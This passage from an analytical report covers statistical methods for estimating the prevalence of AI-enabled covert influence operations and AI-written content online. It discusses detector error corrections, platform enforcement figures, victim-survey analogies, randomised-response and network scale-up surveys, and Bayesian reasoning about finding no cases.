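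Growth causes an error in the same direction. The formula substitutes discoveries per year for new operations per year, which works only when the two are about equal. If the number of AI-enabled operations is rising quickly, discoveries lag behind new operations.

As a rough example of the method, OpenAI's 30 exposures in two and a half years come to 12 a year. The campaign against Takaichi had run for about four months when OpenAI reported it, and "Bogus Bylines" for about 15. If operations typically run for 4 to 15 months before OpenAI reports them, between 4 and 15 operations that it would later expose would be in progress at any time. Two cases are far too few for a reliable estimate, and nearly all the biases above make the result an undercount of all hidden operations. A useful estimate would need the earliest and latest possible start dates and the date of first detection for every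 published case.

Detection also takes staff time, so p depends on the number of operations. *Terror Queues* (Kaplan, 2010) models this with undercover agents who cannot search for new plots while working on one they have already found. In its example, 100 plots start each year, each would take a year to carry out, and there are 30 agents. On average, half of the agents are busy, 40 plots are undetected at any time, and agents stop 60% of all plots.

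In the same equations, doubling the number of new plots while keeping 30 agents raises the number stopped each year from 60 to about 88. The number of undetected plots rises from 40 to about 112, and the share stopped falls to 44%. If AI lets operators run twice as many campaigns while investigation teams stay the same size, takedown counts could rise by almost half even as a larger share of operations escapes. The model may exaggerate this effect for platforms, because software can keep searching while investigators are busy, though investigators still have to link the accounts and write the report.

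## Sampling posts and accounts with imperfect detectors

Epidemiologists estimate how common a disease is by testing a random sample of the population and correcting for the test's errors, rather than relying on hospital cases. Researchers can do the same with posts or accounts, using software or trained reviewers as the test. This avoids a problem with takedown counts, which depend on how many investigators were available that year. The result still depends on the test's error rates and on whether a single post or account reveals what the researchers want to count.

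### The Rogan-Gladen correction

A test misses some true cases and flags some non-cases, so the share of a sample that it flags is a mixture:

flagged share = sensitivity × true prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true prevalence).

Solving this for the true prevalence gives the formula that W. J. Rogan and B. Gladen published in 1978:

true prevalence = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

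If a detector with 80% sensitivity flags 3% of a random sample of posts as AI-written, the estimated prevalence depends heavily on the detector's specificity.

| Specificity | Estimated true prevalence |
| --- | --- |
| 100% | 3.75% |
| 99% | 2.5% |
| 98% | 1.3% |
| 97% | 0% |
| 96% | −1.3%, which is impossible |

If a detector with 80% sensitivity and 98% specificity flags 300 of 10,000 sampled posts, the sample would contain about 128 AI-written ones. The detector would flag 103 of these, plus 197 of the other 9,872 posts. At 97% specificity, false alarms alone would explain all 300 flags. Below 97%, the estimate is negative, which means that the assumed error rates are wrong or that chance has distorted the sample. Sensitivity matters less here. With specificity at 99%, cutting sensitivity from 80% to 60% raises the estimate only from 2.5% to 3.4%.

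Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, apply the formula to a survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant women in East Africa, or 5.3%, tested positive for HIV. In a separate study that compared the same kind of rapid test with a laboratory test, the rapid test correctly identified 208 of 221 women with HIV and 31 of 32 without it, so its sensitivity was 94.1% and its specificity 96.9%. The corrected prevalence is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points.

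That estimate depends on a single false positive among 32 women. If there had been none, the corrected figure would have been 5.7%, and if there had been two, it would have been negative. A survey therefore needs a large validation sample for its detector as well as a large survey sample.

The detector's error rates must also hold for the surveyed population. *From case counts to probability sampling*, a simulation study of pandemic surveillance, notes that the estimator is unbiased in large samples only if the test's characteristics stay constant. This assumption is reasonable for a laboratory test over a few weeks but risky for an AI detector, which must classify text from new models and of new kinds every month.

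### Why rare cases get lost in false alarms

Suppose 1 in 1,000 accounts on a platform belongs to an influence operation, and a detector has 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity. In a survey of a million accounts, it would flag 900 of the 1,000 operation accounts and 9,990 genuine ones, so about one in 12 flagged accounts would belong to an operation.

The correction can in principle recover the true figure, but it depends on a small difference in the number of flagged accounts. If the platform had no operation accounts, the detector would still flag 10,000 accounts, compared with 10,890 in the example. To tell the two cases apart, analysts would need to know the false-alarm rate to within about 0.09 percentage points. Even testing the detector on 50,000 accounts known to be genuine would barely give that precision.

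A more specific detector would do much better. If it wrongly flagged only one genuine account in 10,000, there would be about 100 false alarms, and 90% of its flags would be right. Pangram, which sells AI-detection software, estimates that its product has about this false-positive rate. But that product detects AI-written text, and nobody has shown that a detector can identify members of influence operations with anything like that accuracy.

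Detectors of AI text are also easier to calibrate than detectors of influence operations. Almost everything on the web before 2022 was written without a modern language model, so any flag on a page from that time is almost certainly a false alarm. Influence operations have no equivalent period, because fake political accounts have existed for about as long as social media.

### How common AI-written text is

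Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, used old pages in this way. They sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, covering January 2019 to August 2026. They set their main detector, an open version of Pangram's software, to wrongly flag 1% of human text in benchmark collections. On real pages from before 2022, it flagged 4.5% of English pages and 28.5% of pages in both English and another language. As a check, they ran Pangram's commercial detector on 20,100 of the old pages, and it flagged two.

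The difference between benchmark and real error rates can greatly change a prevalence estimate. Suppose the open detector flagged 30% of a batch of bilingual pages and caught 72.5% of AI text. With the benchmark specificity of 99%, the estimated prevalence would be 41%. With the specificity of 71.5% measured on old pages, it would be about 3%.

After correcting for such errors, Visokay and colleagues estimate that AI had written or edited text on about 24% of pages by August 2026. Their false-alarm rates are well founded, but sensitivity is harder to measure. They had no large set of ordinary web pages known to contain AI text, so they relied on benchmark collections, where the main detector caught between 66% and 100% of English AI text. A change in sensitivity on real pages over time would look the same in their data as a change in prevalence.

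Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) used the same archive and open detector in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* for the Pew Research Center, but did not correct for the detector's errors. They flagged 10% of English-language pages from July 2026. Visokay and colleagues' estimate for English-only pages a month later is 33%.

False alarms cannot explain why Pew's figure is lower, because correcting for them would lower it further. Pew's analysis flagged only about 1% of .com pages from before ChatGPT, which suggests a stricter setting that also misses more AI text. Missed AI text would explain the whole gap between 10% and 33% only if the detector caught about 28% of the AI-written and AI-edited pages. Differences in which pages each team counted may also explain part of the gap.

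Neither study covers social media. *Beyond speculation* (Macko, Anantha Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) examines social media posts that matched claims checked by professional fact-checkers. It classified 0.93% of the 2021 posts and 1.85% of the 2023 posts as machine-generated. At least 93% of the method's flags were correct on benchmark collections, so the paper concludes that AI generated or modified at least 1.7% of the 2023 posts.

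That reasoning is faulty because at least about half of the texts in those collections were machine-made, and the share of flags that are correct falls sharply when true cases are rare. The conclusion may still be about right. If all the flags from 2021 were false alarms and the method caught 50% of AI posts, as it did on a social media benchmark, the Rogan-Gladen estimate for 2023 is 1.9%.

In a larger survey, *Machines in the Crowd?*, La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025) examined comments from 51 Reddit forums between 2022 and 2024. They counted only texts that their detector rated as at least 99% likely to be machine-generated. The share peaked at 8.5% in r/teenagers, and did not exceed 1.3% in any month in r/politics. These figures are deliberately conservative and now two years old.

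More recent data show much higher rates for long posts. According to 404 Media's *LinkedIn and X Are Flooded With AI Spam, Browsing Data Suggests*, Pangram analysed about a million posts that users of its browser extension saw over two months in 2026. Among posts longer than 250 words, AI probably wrote 41% on LinkedIn, about a third on X and about a tenth on Reddit. The Decoder's *LinkedIn is the undisputed king of long-form AI slop* reports that 98% of replies on Reddit were human-written.

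The extension measures what people see, which is closer to exposure than a sample of everything published. But its users chose to install an AI detector and to share their data. Pangram's chief executive, Max Spero, thinks this makes the figures a lower bound, because such people are more likely to block accounts that post AI text. That is plausible, though people might also install a detector because their feeds already contain a lot of AI text.

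### Meta's prevalence figures and fake accounts

Platforms run their own surveys. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* defines prevalence as the percentage of content views that go to violating content, so a post with a million views counts for far more than one with ten. Meta estimates this from labelled samples of content. In the last quarter of 2025, violent and graphic content made up 0.15% to 0.16% of views on Facebook, down from 0.19% to 0.20%.

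Changes in labelling can look like changes in prevalence. On Instagram, the figure for adult nudity and sexual activity rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in the same quarter, which Meta attributes to better reviewer training and workflows. If reviewers had gone from recognising 60% of violations to 92%, that alone would produce the rise. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gives the same explanation for several increases in the previous quarter. Meta plans to use AI tools to measure prevalence in its next reports, so comparisons with earlier figures will need care.

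Meta reports influence operations as individual cases and does not give their prevalence. A reviewer looking at one post can usually tell whether it contains nudity, but not whether its author works for a foreign ministry.

In its report under the EU's Code of Conduct on Disinformation, Meta (2026) estimates that fake accounts made up about 4% of Facebook's daily users in the third quarter of 2025 and 5% in the fourth. Because both figures are rounded, the real rise could be anything from almost nothing to almost two percentage points. Over the same period, the number of fake accounts Meta acted on rose by 59%, from 692 million to 1.1 billion. The estimated share and the number acted on measure different things, since Meta removes many accounts before they have done anything.

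Estimates of automation vary even more, partly because they count different things. The Regulatory Review's *The Regulatory Vacuum in AI-Amplified Influence Operations* cites a study that attributes roughly 25% of Twitter activity to amplification by automated accounts. That is a share of activity rather than of accounts, and a few busy accounts can produce a lot of activity. *LinkedIn adds a ‘seems like AI slop’ button* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that LinkedIn has blocked billions of automated attempts to comment in a few months. Those comments never appeared, so the figure counts attempts rather than what users read.

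### Misinformation on six platforms in Europe

The most careful cross-platform survey comes from SIMODS, a European project that measures misleading content. Its latest results, in Science Feedback's *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2026), cover six platforms in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain in October 2025. The researchers collected about 3.3 million posts by searching for roughly 100 keywords per language on the war in Ukraine, climate change, health, migration and national politics. They then drew a random sample of 500 posts per platform and country, with each post's chance of selection proportional to its views.

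Professional fact-checkers served as the detector. One labelled all the posts for a country, and a second independently checked 100 of the 500 from each platform. The confidence intervals allow for disagreement between them as well as for chance. For posts that contained misinformation, the fact-checkers also recorded whether any images or video looked AI-generated. The last column of the table is the share of posts that contained misinformation multiplied by the share of those posts with images or video that looked AI-generated.

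| Platform | Posts with misinformation (95% interval) | Share of these with AI images or video | Posts with both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TikTok | 25.0% (22.6–27.5%) | 24% | 6.0% |
| Facebook | 14.9% (13.2–16.8%) | 7% | 1.0% |
| YouTube | 12.3% (10.6–13.9%) | 19% | 2.3% |
| X | 10.6% (9.0–12.2%) | 4.4% | 0.5% |
| Instagram | 7.7% (6.5–9.2%) | 2.6% | 0.2% |
| LinkedIn | 1.0% (0.5–1.5%) | 0% | 0% |

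These shares cover only posts found by keyword search, so they do not mean that a quarter of all TikTok videos are misinformation. Half of the keywords, such as "geoengineering", were ambiguous or common in false claims, and the calculation leaves out entertainment and other irrelevant posts. The comparison between platforms is more reliable, since the researchers used the same method everywhere and the results broadly matched those from the spring.

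The AI figures are probably too low, because the fact-checkers identified AI by eye and did not try to judge text. Labels would have been a poor substitute, since only 16.5% of the AI-generated misinformation they found had a visible one.

### AI content, fake accounts and influence operations

People often treat AI-generated content, inauthentic accounts and covert influence operations as one problem, but a measurement of one says little about the others.

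Most AI-generated content has nothing to do with propaganda. Wu, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity*, scored 995,629 LinkedIn posts and compared the fifth of users who used AI most with the fifth who used it least. The heavy AI users wrote about politics in 1.6% of their posts, compared with 5.9% for the light users, and wrote more about jobs and technology.

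The share of posts written by AI is only weakly connected to the scale of influence operations. Suppose a million posts discuss an election, and AI wrote 100,000 of them. Influence operations posted 2,000 of the million, half of them written by AI. If the operations doubled their output, the AI share would rise from 10% to about 10.1%, too small a change for a survey to detect reliably. If ordinary users instead polished another 50,000 of the posts with ChatGPT, the share would rise to 15% without any change in the operations.

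An operation can also use AI without publishing much AI-generated text. A perfect AI detector would not flag most of what "Dark Clark" published, because its Russian operators used ChatGPT mainly for internal reports.

La Cava and colleagues sampled 51 Reddit forums, including r/changemyview. Their data run to December 2024, so they overlap with the first weeks of the University of Zurich's secret experiment on r/changemyview. The survey found that discussion forums had the lowest rates of AI text of any type of forum. That may well be right, since the experiment produced only about 1,500 comments in four months. But the survey's results would have looked much the same without the covert AI campaign running in one of those forums.

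The number of fake accounts is not a much better guide to influence operations. Meta removed 1.1 billion fake accounts from Facebook in the last quarter of 2025, about 700,000 for every account in the nine case summaries of its August 2026 report. The periods differ and Meta does not find every operation, but even if the ratio were off by a factor of a hundred, operations would make up a tiny fraction of fake accounts. Meta acknowledges in its *Scam Protection Center* that it can't always know what each fake account would have been used for. A platform could halve its fake accounts by blocking scammers without affecting any influence operations.

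The SIMODS figures measure a fourth quantity, false or misleading content. Science Feedback's researchers use the term "mis/disinformation" because they can't determine intent from isolated posts. Health made up 43% of the misinformation they found, and the most common narrative was that diet or natural remedies can treat major diseases. Some people who post such claims are selling something, and many presumably believe what they post. Fact-checkers would also label a true story credible even if an influence operation had posted it.

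### What a sample of posts leaves out

Surveys of AI text mostly exclude short posts, but several influence operations have relied on short replies and slogans, which are easy to produce in bulk. Wu and colleagues left out posts of fewer than 50 words, as did Pangram's analysis of its users' feeds, according to PPC Land. La Cava and colleagues kept only comments of at least 250 tokens (words or pieces of words), which left 9 million of their 38 million comments.

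Detectors can also disagree when people and AI both work on a text. Visokay and colleagues' main detector flagged 94% of a set of essays and scientific texts that people had written together with AI, but their second detector flagged only 34%. Translation also makes it less clear which texts count as AI-generated. Macko and colleagues point out that some of the texts they flagged from earlier years may have come from older translation software rather than a language model.

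Detection is even harder in languages other than English. The open Pangram detector caught only 36% of non-English AI text, compared with 71% for the commercial version on the same material. For non-English pages, the denominator in the Rogan-Gladen formula was about 0.37, so any error in the flagged share nearly triples in the final estimate. The multilingual test data did not include Japanese or French, so they are not direct evidence of how well the detector would have worked on the campaign against Sanae Takaichi or on propaganda in francophone Africa.

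Better detectors would solve much of this, but they would not reveal coordination from single posts. In the "Fish Food" case, six accounts each posted one tweet from the same prompt. A survey that sampled one tweet in 1,000 would have about a 0.6% chance of including any of the six. Its chance of including two, the minimum for noticing a pattern, would be about 1 in 67,000. Sampling accounts and tracing each one's connections would work better.

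Private channels are outside the sample. Common Crawl does not collect pages behind a login, and no public dataset includes direct messages. A survey would therefore miss messages like the ones Chinese operators said they sent to a pro-Taiwan account on X.

### Who can draw the sample

The EU's Digital Services Act is meant to give researchers access to platforms' data. Researchers otherwise have no complete list of posts or accounts to sample at random. Article 40(12) covers publicly available data from very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

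Science Feedback tested this provision in December 2024 and October 2025 by asking all six platforms for a random sample of 200,000 posts per language. Only LinkedIn supplied one. TikTok and YouTube gave access to interfaces for downloading data, but building a comparable sample from them took more work. For Facebook, Instagram and X, the researchers had to use search functions and third-party tools. The survey therefore depends on keywords, so the consortium has since studied how much the choice of keywords affects the results.

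Researchers request non-public data through a separate portal, which the European Commission opened in November 2025. On 12 January 2026, Science Feedback submitted six requests for records of how much money accounts earn, and it had received no reply when it published its report that March. Two months is too short to judge the system. The portal matters more for studying influence operations than access to public posts does, because it could in principle give approved researchers the login and device records they need to connect accounts.

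The United States has no equivalent law, according to The Regulatory Review. Some American researchers collect data from users instead. Rutgers' *Social AI Feed Detector* is a browser extension that records and scores the posts that consenting participants see on X and LinkedIn. It doesn't need a platform's cooperation, but it covers only posts of at least 250 characters and can't show what happens outside participants' feeds.

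On 10 October 2025, eleven members of Congress (2025) wrote to the heads of Meta, X, YouTube and Reddit, requesting answers within a month. They first asked what percentage of all accounts, content created and interactions came from likely bot accounts. They also asked how many of these accounts were foreign, and how many of the foreign ones dealt with explicitly political content.

Asking for three separate percentages was sensible, because 1% of accounts could produce 20% of the comments. But "likely bot" is the wrong category for counting influence operations. It includes scammers' automated accounts and excludes fake personas run by hand, such as those run by the hundreds of staff in the Chinese "cyber special operations". The members also asked how the platforms detect bots, but not how often their methods are wrong. A company could answer every question accurately and still report only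 the share of accounts its software flags. To estimate the true share, the members would also need the software's sensitivity and specificity, measured on a random sample of accounts that investigators had checked by hand.

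## Surveys of targets and participants

Researchers can rarely tell from a sampled post who ordered it or whether it fooled anyone. Some of the people involved may know, so another approach is to survey them. Criminologists got their first national measurement of the dark figure of crime by surveying victims. For influence operations, the two groups worth surveying are the people targeted and the people paid to take part.

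### How victim surveys found unreported crime

In the mid-1960s a US presidential commission asked 10,000 households what crimes they had suffered and whether they had told the police. Eckroth's *Historical Perspective on the National Crime Victimization Survey* describes a large gap between the crimes suffered and the crimes reported. Ennis (1967), in *Criminal Victimization in the United States*, found that victims left nearly half of the crimes unreported. The US government began a regular survey in 1972 and still runs it.

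Researchers choose households without regard to whether anybody there called the police, so the survey estimates the total directly, and the share reported to the police can be calculated from it. The table gives figures from *Criminal Victimization, 2024* (Tapp and Coen, 2025).

| Crime | Estimated number | Share reported to police |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All violent crime except homicide | 6.7 million | 48% |
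| Burglary | 1.1 million | 41% |
| Motor vehicle theft | 0.8 million | 75% |
| Other theft | 10.6 million | 25% |

Burglary victims did not report about 650,000 of 1.1 million burglaries. The unreported crimes also differ from the reported ones. Car thefts were about 6% of the property crimes in the survey but 16% of those reported to the police. According to *Surveying Victims*, a National Academies volume, scattered early studies had already suggested that the dark figure might be both very large and highly selective.

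Even these surveys measure rare crimes imprecisely. The estimated share of robberies reported to police rose from 42% in 2023 to 73% in 2024, but victims' habits can hardly have changed that much in a year. There are only about 2 robberies a year per 1,000 people, so the 2024 sample of 109,341 people included few victims.

Survey estimates also depend on the questions. In 2024 the Bureau of Justice Statistics gave half the sample in its National Crime Victimization Survey (NCVS) the old questionnaire and half a new one. The new one yielded a rate of 28.7 violent crimes per 1,000 people, compared with 23.3 for the old one, and its rate for property crime was 41% higher. The new figures are in Truman and Tapp (2026), *Preliminary Victimization Estimates from the NCVS, 2025*.

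British figures show a wider gap for fraud. The Office for National Statistics estimates that people in England and Wales experienced 4.5 million frauds in the year to June 2026, while the national reporting service received 348,944 reports directly, or about one for every 13 frauds. The comparison is rough, because industry bodies also refer cases and the two sources cover slightly different periods and victims. The survey behind the estimate leaves out crimes without a specific victim, such as drug possession and crimes against the state, and much covert propaganda is more like these crimes than like burglary.

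### Asking targets whether anyone deceived them

Victim surveys rely on respondents knowing that something happened to them. Most fraud victims eventually notice missing money, but targets of covert propaganda usually have no similar sign.

Several recent polls have asked about AI-made political deception. In October 2026, *40% of voters say they've been fooled by AI ads this campaign* (Rafferty, 2026) reported on a US poll by Scripps News and Talker Research. An updated version of the story put the figure at 43%. Both figures are hard to interpret because people who never found out that an ad fooled them will answer "no". The poll also concerned political advertisements, many of which come from candidates who put their names on them.

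A British poll by Opinium for the think tank Demos asked a broader question of 2,005 adults online between 30 April and 6 May 2026 (Opinium, *AI, elections and online misinformation*). Cooke (2026) reported in The Independent that 30% said they had seen a deepfake or other AI-generated video, audio clip or image of a candidate or politician before the May elections, and 16% said they had seen more than five. Demos extrapolated the 30% to 16.5 million adults who "saw" political deepfakes.

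Another 39% were unsure. With 2,005 respondents, chance alone could move the 30% by about two percentage points, but if everyone who was unsure had seen one, the figure would be 69%. The range from 30% to 69% assumes that every definite answer was right.

Amacher, Banner and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI-Generated Media on Election Security*, tested how often people correctly judge whether a video is a deepfake. They showed 632 Americans one video each, for or against a fictional housing measure, then told them it might be a deepfake. Among those who had watched a deepfake, 16.4% identified it and 58.7% thought it was real. Among viewers of deepfakes and real videos combined, 19.3% of answers were "deepfake". The researchers assigned the videos at random, so if about half the participants saw each kind, about 22% of those who watched a real video called it a deepfake.

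As detectors, these viewers had a sensitivity of about 16% and a specificity of about 78%. The Rogan-Gladen correction divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is −0.06 here and would be zero for random guessing. If anything, viewers were slightly more likely to say "deepfake" after watching a real video than after a deepfake, though chance could explain the difference. No correction can recover the true prevalence from answers like these.

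Deepfakes may have been harder to spot in the experiment than they are in real life. Participants saw an unfamiliar speaker with no surrounding comments or fact-checks, whereas the politician people named most often in the British poll was Donald Trump, and many fakes of a famous person are probably easy to spot. But if that is why people answered the poll accurately, it mostly measured crude, satirical or already debunked material and would miss a successful covert operation. Reported exposure can also rise because the news covers deepfakes more, even if people see no more of them.

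The polls are still useful for measuring public worry and confidence, but counting deepfakes requires searching for them. The UK's Electoral Commission launched a detection pilot in May 2026 to map the scale of the problem, though neither polling nor detection would count influence operations.

Some targets know that someone approached them. Dissidents receive threats, editors receive pitches from unfamiliar freelancers, and the Chinese operators who attacked Sanae Takaichi claimed to have asked Japanese influencers for support. A survey could ask editors to search their inboxes for the names of the seven invented journalists in "Bogus Bylines", so their answers would depend on records instead of memory. The survey would measure the reach of a known operation, but it might also turn up other suspicious names.

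### What paid propaganda workers have told researchers

The best-known study of the workers is *Architects of Networked Disinformation* (2018), for which Jonathan Corpus Ong and Jason Cabañes interviewed people in the Philippines who ran fake accounts for political clients, as well as the strategists who directed them. They spoke to six executives, five anonymous influencers and nine fake-account operators, according to Coconuts' *Advertising and PR executives are leading the Philippines’ troll armies*.

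The work was organised like an advertising campaign. Executives hired influencers to spread the messages and account operators to like and share them, so that a candidate seemed popular. Many operators did it for the money, while the executives cared more about prestige. The people in charge had day jobs in advertising, public relations, computer programming or political administration, according to UMass Amherst, where Ong taught. The researchers wrote in the news site Rappler that informants had given them passwords to fake accounts. This let them check what people told them against what the accounts did, which few studies of hidden work can do.

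Twenty interviews can help explain how the industry works, but they cannot establish how large it is. The researchers interviewed people they could find who agreed to talk, so the proportion of operators among them cannot be used to estimate the proportion in the country. The study also predates modern generative AI, which may now do some of the account operators' work.

Reporting on American influencers shows that paid political posting is common enough for people to have set prices. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found that some political efforts hire firms that pay little-known creators small sums for large numbers of nearly identical posts. Semafor reported in May 2026 that Tom Steyer's campaign in California had offered creators from $10 a post to nearly half a million dollars for consulting. An opinion piece in the Los Angeles Times (2025) described alleged payments to conservative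 influencers for opposing limits on buying soda with food stamps. The scheme unravelled after a reporter noticed near-identical messages on several prominent accounts.

Only some of this activity fits the definition of an influence operation. A campaign that reports its payments is not hiding who is behind the posts, even if individual creators forget to mention the money. California's disclosures could still help researchers test a survey by asking creators whom a campaign has named as paid and seeing how many admit it. Secretly paid creators would probably admit it less often, so the result would be an upper limit on their admission rate.

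### Three ways to ask a sensitive question

Someone who took covert political money has good reason to deny it, even in an anonymous survey. Statisticians have developed methods that let people answer without revealing anything definite about themselves.

The statistician Stanley Warner proposed randomised response in 1965. In one common version, each respondent privately rolls a die. On a one they must answer "yes", on a six they must answer "no", and on anything else they must tell the truth. The interviewer never sees the die. One-sixth of the answers are therefore forced to be "yes", and two-thirds are truthful:

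share of "yes" answers = 1/6 + (2/3) × true share,

true share = (share of "yes" answers − 1/6) / (2/3).

If 20% of creators answer "yes", the estimate is (0.200 − 0.167) / 0.667 = 5%. About one in five of those who said "yes" would really have taken the money, so a "yes" is weak evidence that any individual took it.

The method relies on people following the die's instructions. Some innocent people don't like saying "yes" to an accusation, even when the rules require it. Suppose one in 20 of the people who roll a one says "no" instead. The estimate then falls to 3.75% if the true share is 5%, and to −0.25% if the true share is 1%.

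In a list experiment, researchers randomly split the sample in two. One half gets a list of, say, four harmless activities, such as reviewing a product or attending a trade fair. The other half gets the same list plus "took money from an undisclosed client to post about politics". Respondents report only how many items apply to them.

true share = average number in the second group − average number in the first.

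If the two groups' averages are 1.95 and 1.90 items, the estimate is 5%. A respondent's answer stays private unless they have done everything on the list or nothing on it, so researchers need to choose the harmless items carefully.

The network scale-up method asks about other people. Anthropologists and mathematicians developed it after the 1985 Mexico City earthquake, when they wanted to estimate the number of deaths by asking residents how many victims they had known. For a group such as journalists, the formula is

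hidden participants = (participants whom respondents know / everyone in the group whom respondents know) × size of the group.

Suppose a country has 10,000 journalists and researchers interview 500 of them. The researchers ask about groups of known size to estimate how many colleagues each respondent knows. If the average respondent knows 2 of the 200 staff at one newspaper, or 1%, this suggests that he or she knows about 1% of all journalists, or 100 people. The 500 respondents then have 50,000 connections. If they report 400 connections to journalists who took money to plant articles, the estimate is 400 / 50,000 × 10,000 = 80 journalists.

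Secrecy lowers this estimate and gossip raises it. If only a quarter of a participant's colleagues know about the payments, the estimate is 80 when the true number is 320. If respondents also suspect 1% of their innocent colleagues, the estimate rises to about 180. Gossip could easily cause the larger error, because accusations of taking foreign money are common in some countries' politics.

### How many people a survey would need

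The protection these methods offer makes their estimates less precise. The table shows roughly how many respondents each method needs for a 95% interval of the stated width. These numbers hold if everyone follows the instructions and answers in the list experiment have a standard deviation of about 1.

| Method | True share 5%, to within 2 percentage points | True share 1%, to within 0.5 points |
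| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct question, honest answers | 460 | 1,500 |
| Randomised response | 3,500 | 50,000 |
| List experiment | 38,000 | 610,000 |

A direct question can give a better estimate than a list experiment even when some respondents lie. Suppose 5% of creators have taken covert political money and half of those deny it when asked directly. A direct survey of 1,000 creators would find about 2.5%, which is 2.5 percentage points too low. With the same sample, the standard error would be 1.9 points for randomised response and 6.3 for a list experiment. Randomised response is therefore slightly better than the direct question here, and the list experiment is much worse. A well-designed list can reduce the variation in the answers, but probably not enough to make list experiments better than direct questions for rare behaviour.

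None of the methods would work with the general public. If 5,000 people in a country of 50 million adults took part in influence operations, a poll of 2,005 would probably include none of them. Researchers would have to sample occupations where participation is more common, such as influencers, freelance journalists, and staff at public relations and advertising agencies. Press associations and trade bodies have membership lists, though the freelancers whom operators recruit may not be on them. Influencers have no similar list, and a sample from one agency or platform would cover only the people who use it.

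Network scale-up handles rarity best because each interview covers many people. A direct survey of the 500 journalists in the example would include only about four of the 80 participants. But several respondents may describe the same few people, so 400 reports contain much less information than 400 independent cases. The method probably suits journalists, who often know one another's work, better than influencers who work alone from home.

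A simpler improvement is to ask people whether they have been offered such work. Someone who refused a suspicious client has little reason to hide it, and more people receive offers than accept them. Researchers could therefore ask directly, which requires far fewer respondents. The answers would measure recruitment attempts, which would still help show where operators are active.

### Participants who don't know their employer

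Survey methods that protect respondents' privacy, such as randomized response, do not help count people who took part in an influence operation without knowing it. The local staff in "Dark Clark" and most of the freelancers in the African network that Meta removed were apparently unwitting. If researchers asked them whether they had ever worked for a foreign government, they would honestly answer "no". Network scale-up would miss them too, because their colleagues would not know either.

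Questions should therefore cover what a worker can observe. Researchers could ask whether a client paid for political content and hid its identity, supplied finished text to publish under the worker's name, or told the worker not to mention the payment. These questions would catch many unwitting participants, along with people working for ordinary domestic campaigns that failed to disclose a payment. Separating the two groups would require investigating the clients, which conflicts with the promise of anonymity.

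People who work on influence operations usually know whether they used AI themselves, but outsiders often can't tell from the published text. A survey of these workers could therefore help estimate the share of covert work that is AI-enabled. It would miss AI use elsewhere in the operation, such as in a manager's reports to superiors.

The participants researchers could reach are mostly people hired in the target countries. Nobody outside China is going to survey the law-enforcement staff behind the "cyber special operations", so an estimate based on participants would miss operations that rely entirely on their own employees.

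Estimating the number of operations from a survey of participants also requires knowing how many people work on each operation. A survey that reaches 1% of all participants has a 63% chance of including someone from an operation with 100 workers, but only a 1% chance of including someone from an operation with one worker. Researchers could correct for this as they would for sampled accounts, by giving larger operations less weight, but a freelancer who has only exchanged messages with one anonymous client won't know how many other people are involved.

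## What a lack of evidence can show

A survey of journalists may find nobody who took covert money, and a team that monitors an election for three months may find no AI-enabled operation. How much either result shows depends on how good the search was. In *Absence of evidence and evidence of absence*, the philosopher Elliott Sober (2009) holds that an observation favours one hypothesis over another if it was more probable under that hypothesis, and that the ratio of the two probabilities measures how strongly it does so. Finding nothing therefore counts more heavily against a hypothesis the more likely the search was to find something if the hypothesis were true.

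Sober gives the example of a missing fossil. If biologists look for an intermediate form between two species and don't find one, that is only weak evidence against common ancestry, because few animals fossilise and people find few of the fossils that exist.

Bayes's rule turns the ratio into a change of opinion:

odds after the search = odds before × (chance of finding nothing if operations exist) / (chance of finding nothing if none exist).

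If no operations exist and the team doesn't mistake sincere people for one, the team is certain to find nothing, so the bottom number is 1.

### Ten operations and no sightings

Suppose a researcher suspects that ten AI-enabled operations are targeting an election, and that each has a 30% chance of exposure before the vote. If the chances are independent, the probability that all ten go unexposed is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. A researcher who initially thought ten operations and none were equally likely, and then heard of no cases, should now think there is about a 3% chance that the ten exist.

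But the operations may all escape detection for the same reason. For example, they might run AI models on their own computers and post only in closed groups. If there is a 20% chance that this kind of operation is invisible to every observer, the probability of silence rises to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.03, or about 22%, and the researcher should end with an 18% probability that the operations exist. The table adds two other cases, and every case starts from even odds.

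| Hypothesis | Chance that nobody exposes any | Probability after a silent search |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ten operations, each with a 30% chance of exposure | 3% | 3% |
| The same, with a 20% chance that this kind is invisible | 22% | 18% |
| Ten operations, each with a 10% chance of exposure | 35% | 26% |
| One operation with a 30% chance of exposure | 70% | 41% |

If investigators find no influence operations, that is good evidence that there were not ten fairly visible ones, but poor evidence that there was not one. Finding none is also weaker evidence when fewer people are looking, so it means less for an election held after the Stanford Internet Observatory closed than for one held before.

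The starting probability also matters. Someone who was 90% sure that the ten operations existed would end at about 20% in the first row and 67% in the second. Reasonable people can therefore draw different conclusions from the same lack of evidence, especially if they disagree about the chance of invisibility. Hypothesizing more operations would not settle the disagreement. With a 20% chance of invisibility, someone who starts at 50% never falls below about 17%, even if the hypothesis is that there are a thousand operations.

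### No cases in 3,000 posts

Researchers who check a random sample of posts and find none from influence operations can still set an upper limit on how common such posts are. If a share s of all posts belongs to influence operations, the chance that a sample of n posts contains none is (1 − s)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when s is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The 95% upper limit is therefore about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For example, finding no cases in 3,000 posts gives an upper limit of about 0.1%.

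On a platform with 500 million posts a day, 0.1% is 500,000. That is ten times the 50,000 posts that the Chinese law-enforcement user claimed in one status report, across more than 200 platforms. To lower the limit to 5,000 posts a day, the researchers would need to find nothing in 300,000 posts.

Even these limits assume that reviewers would recognise every case they saw. If they recognised only half, the limit would double to a million posts a day. If they recognised 5%, which may be more realistic for a single post without login records, it would be 10 million.

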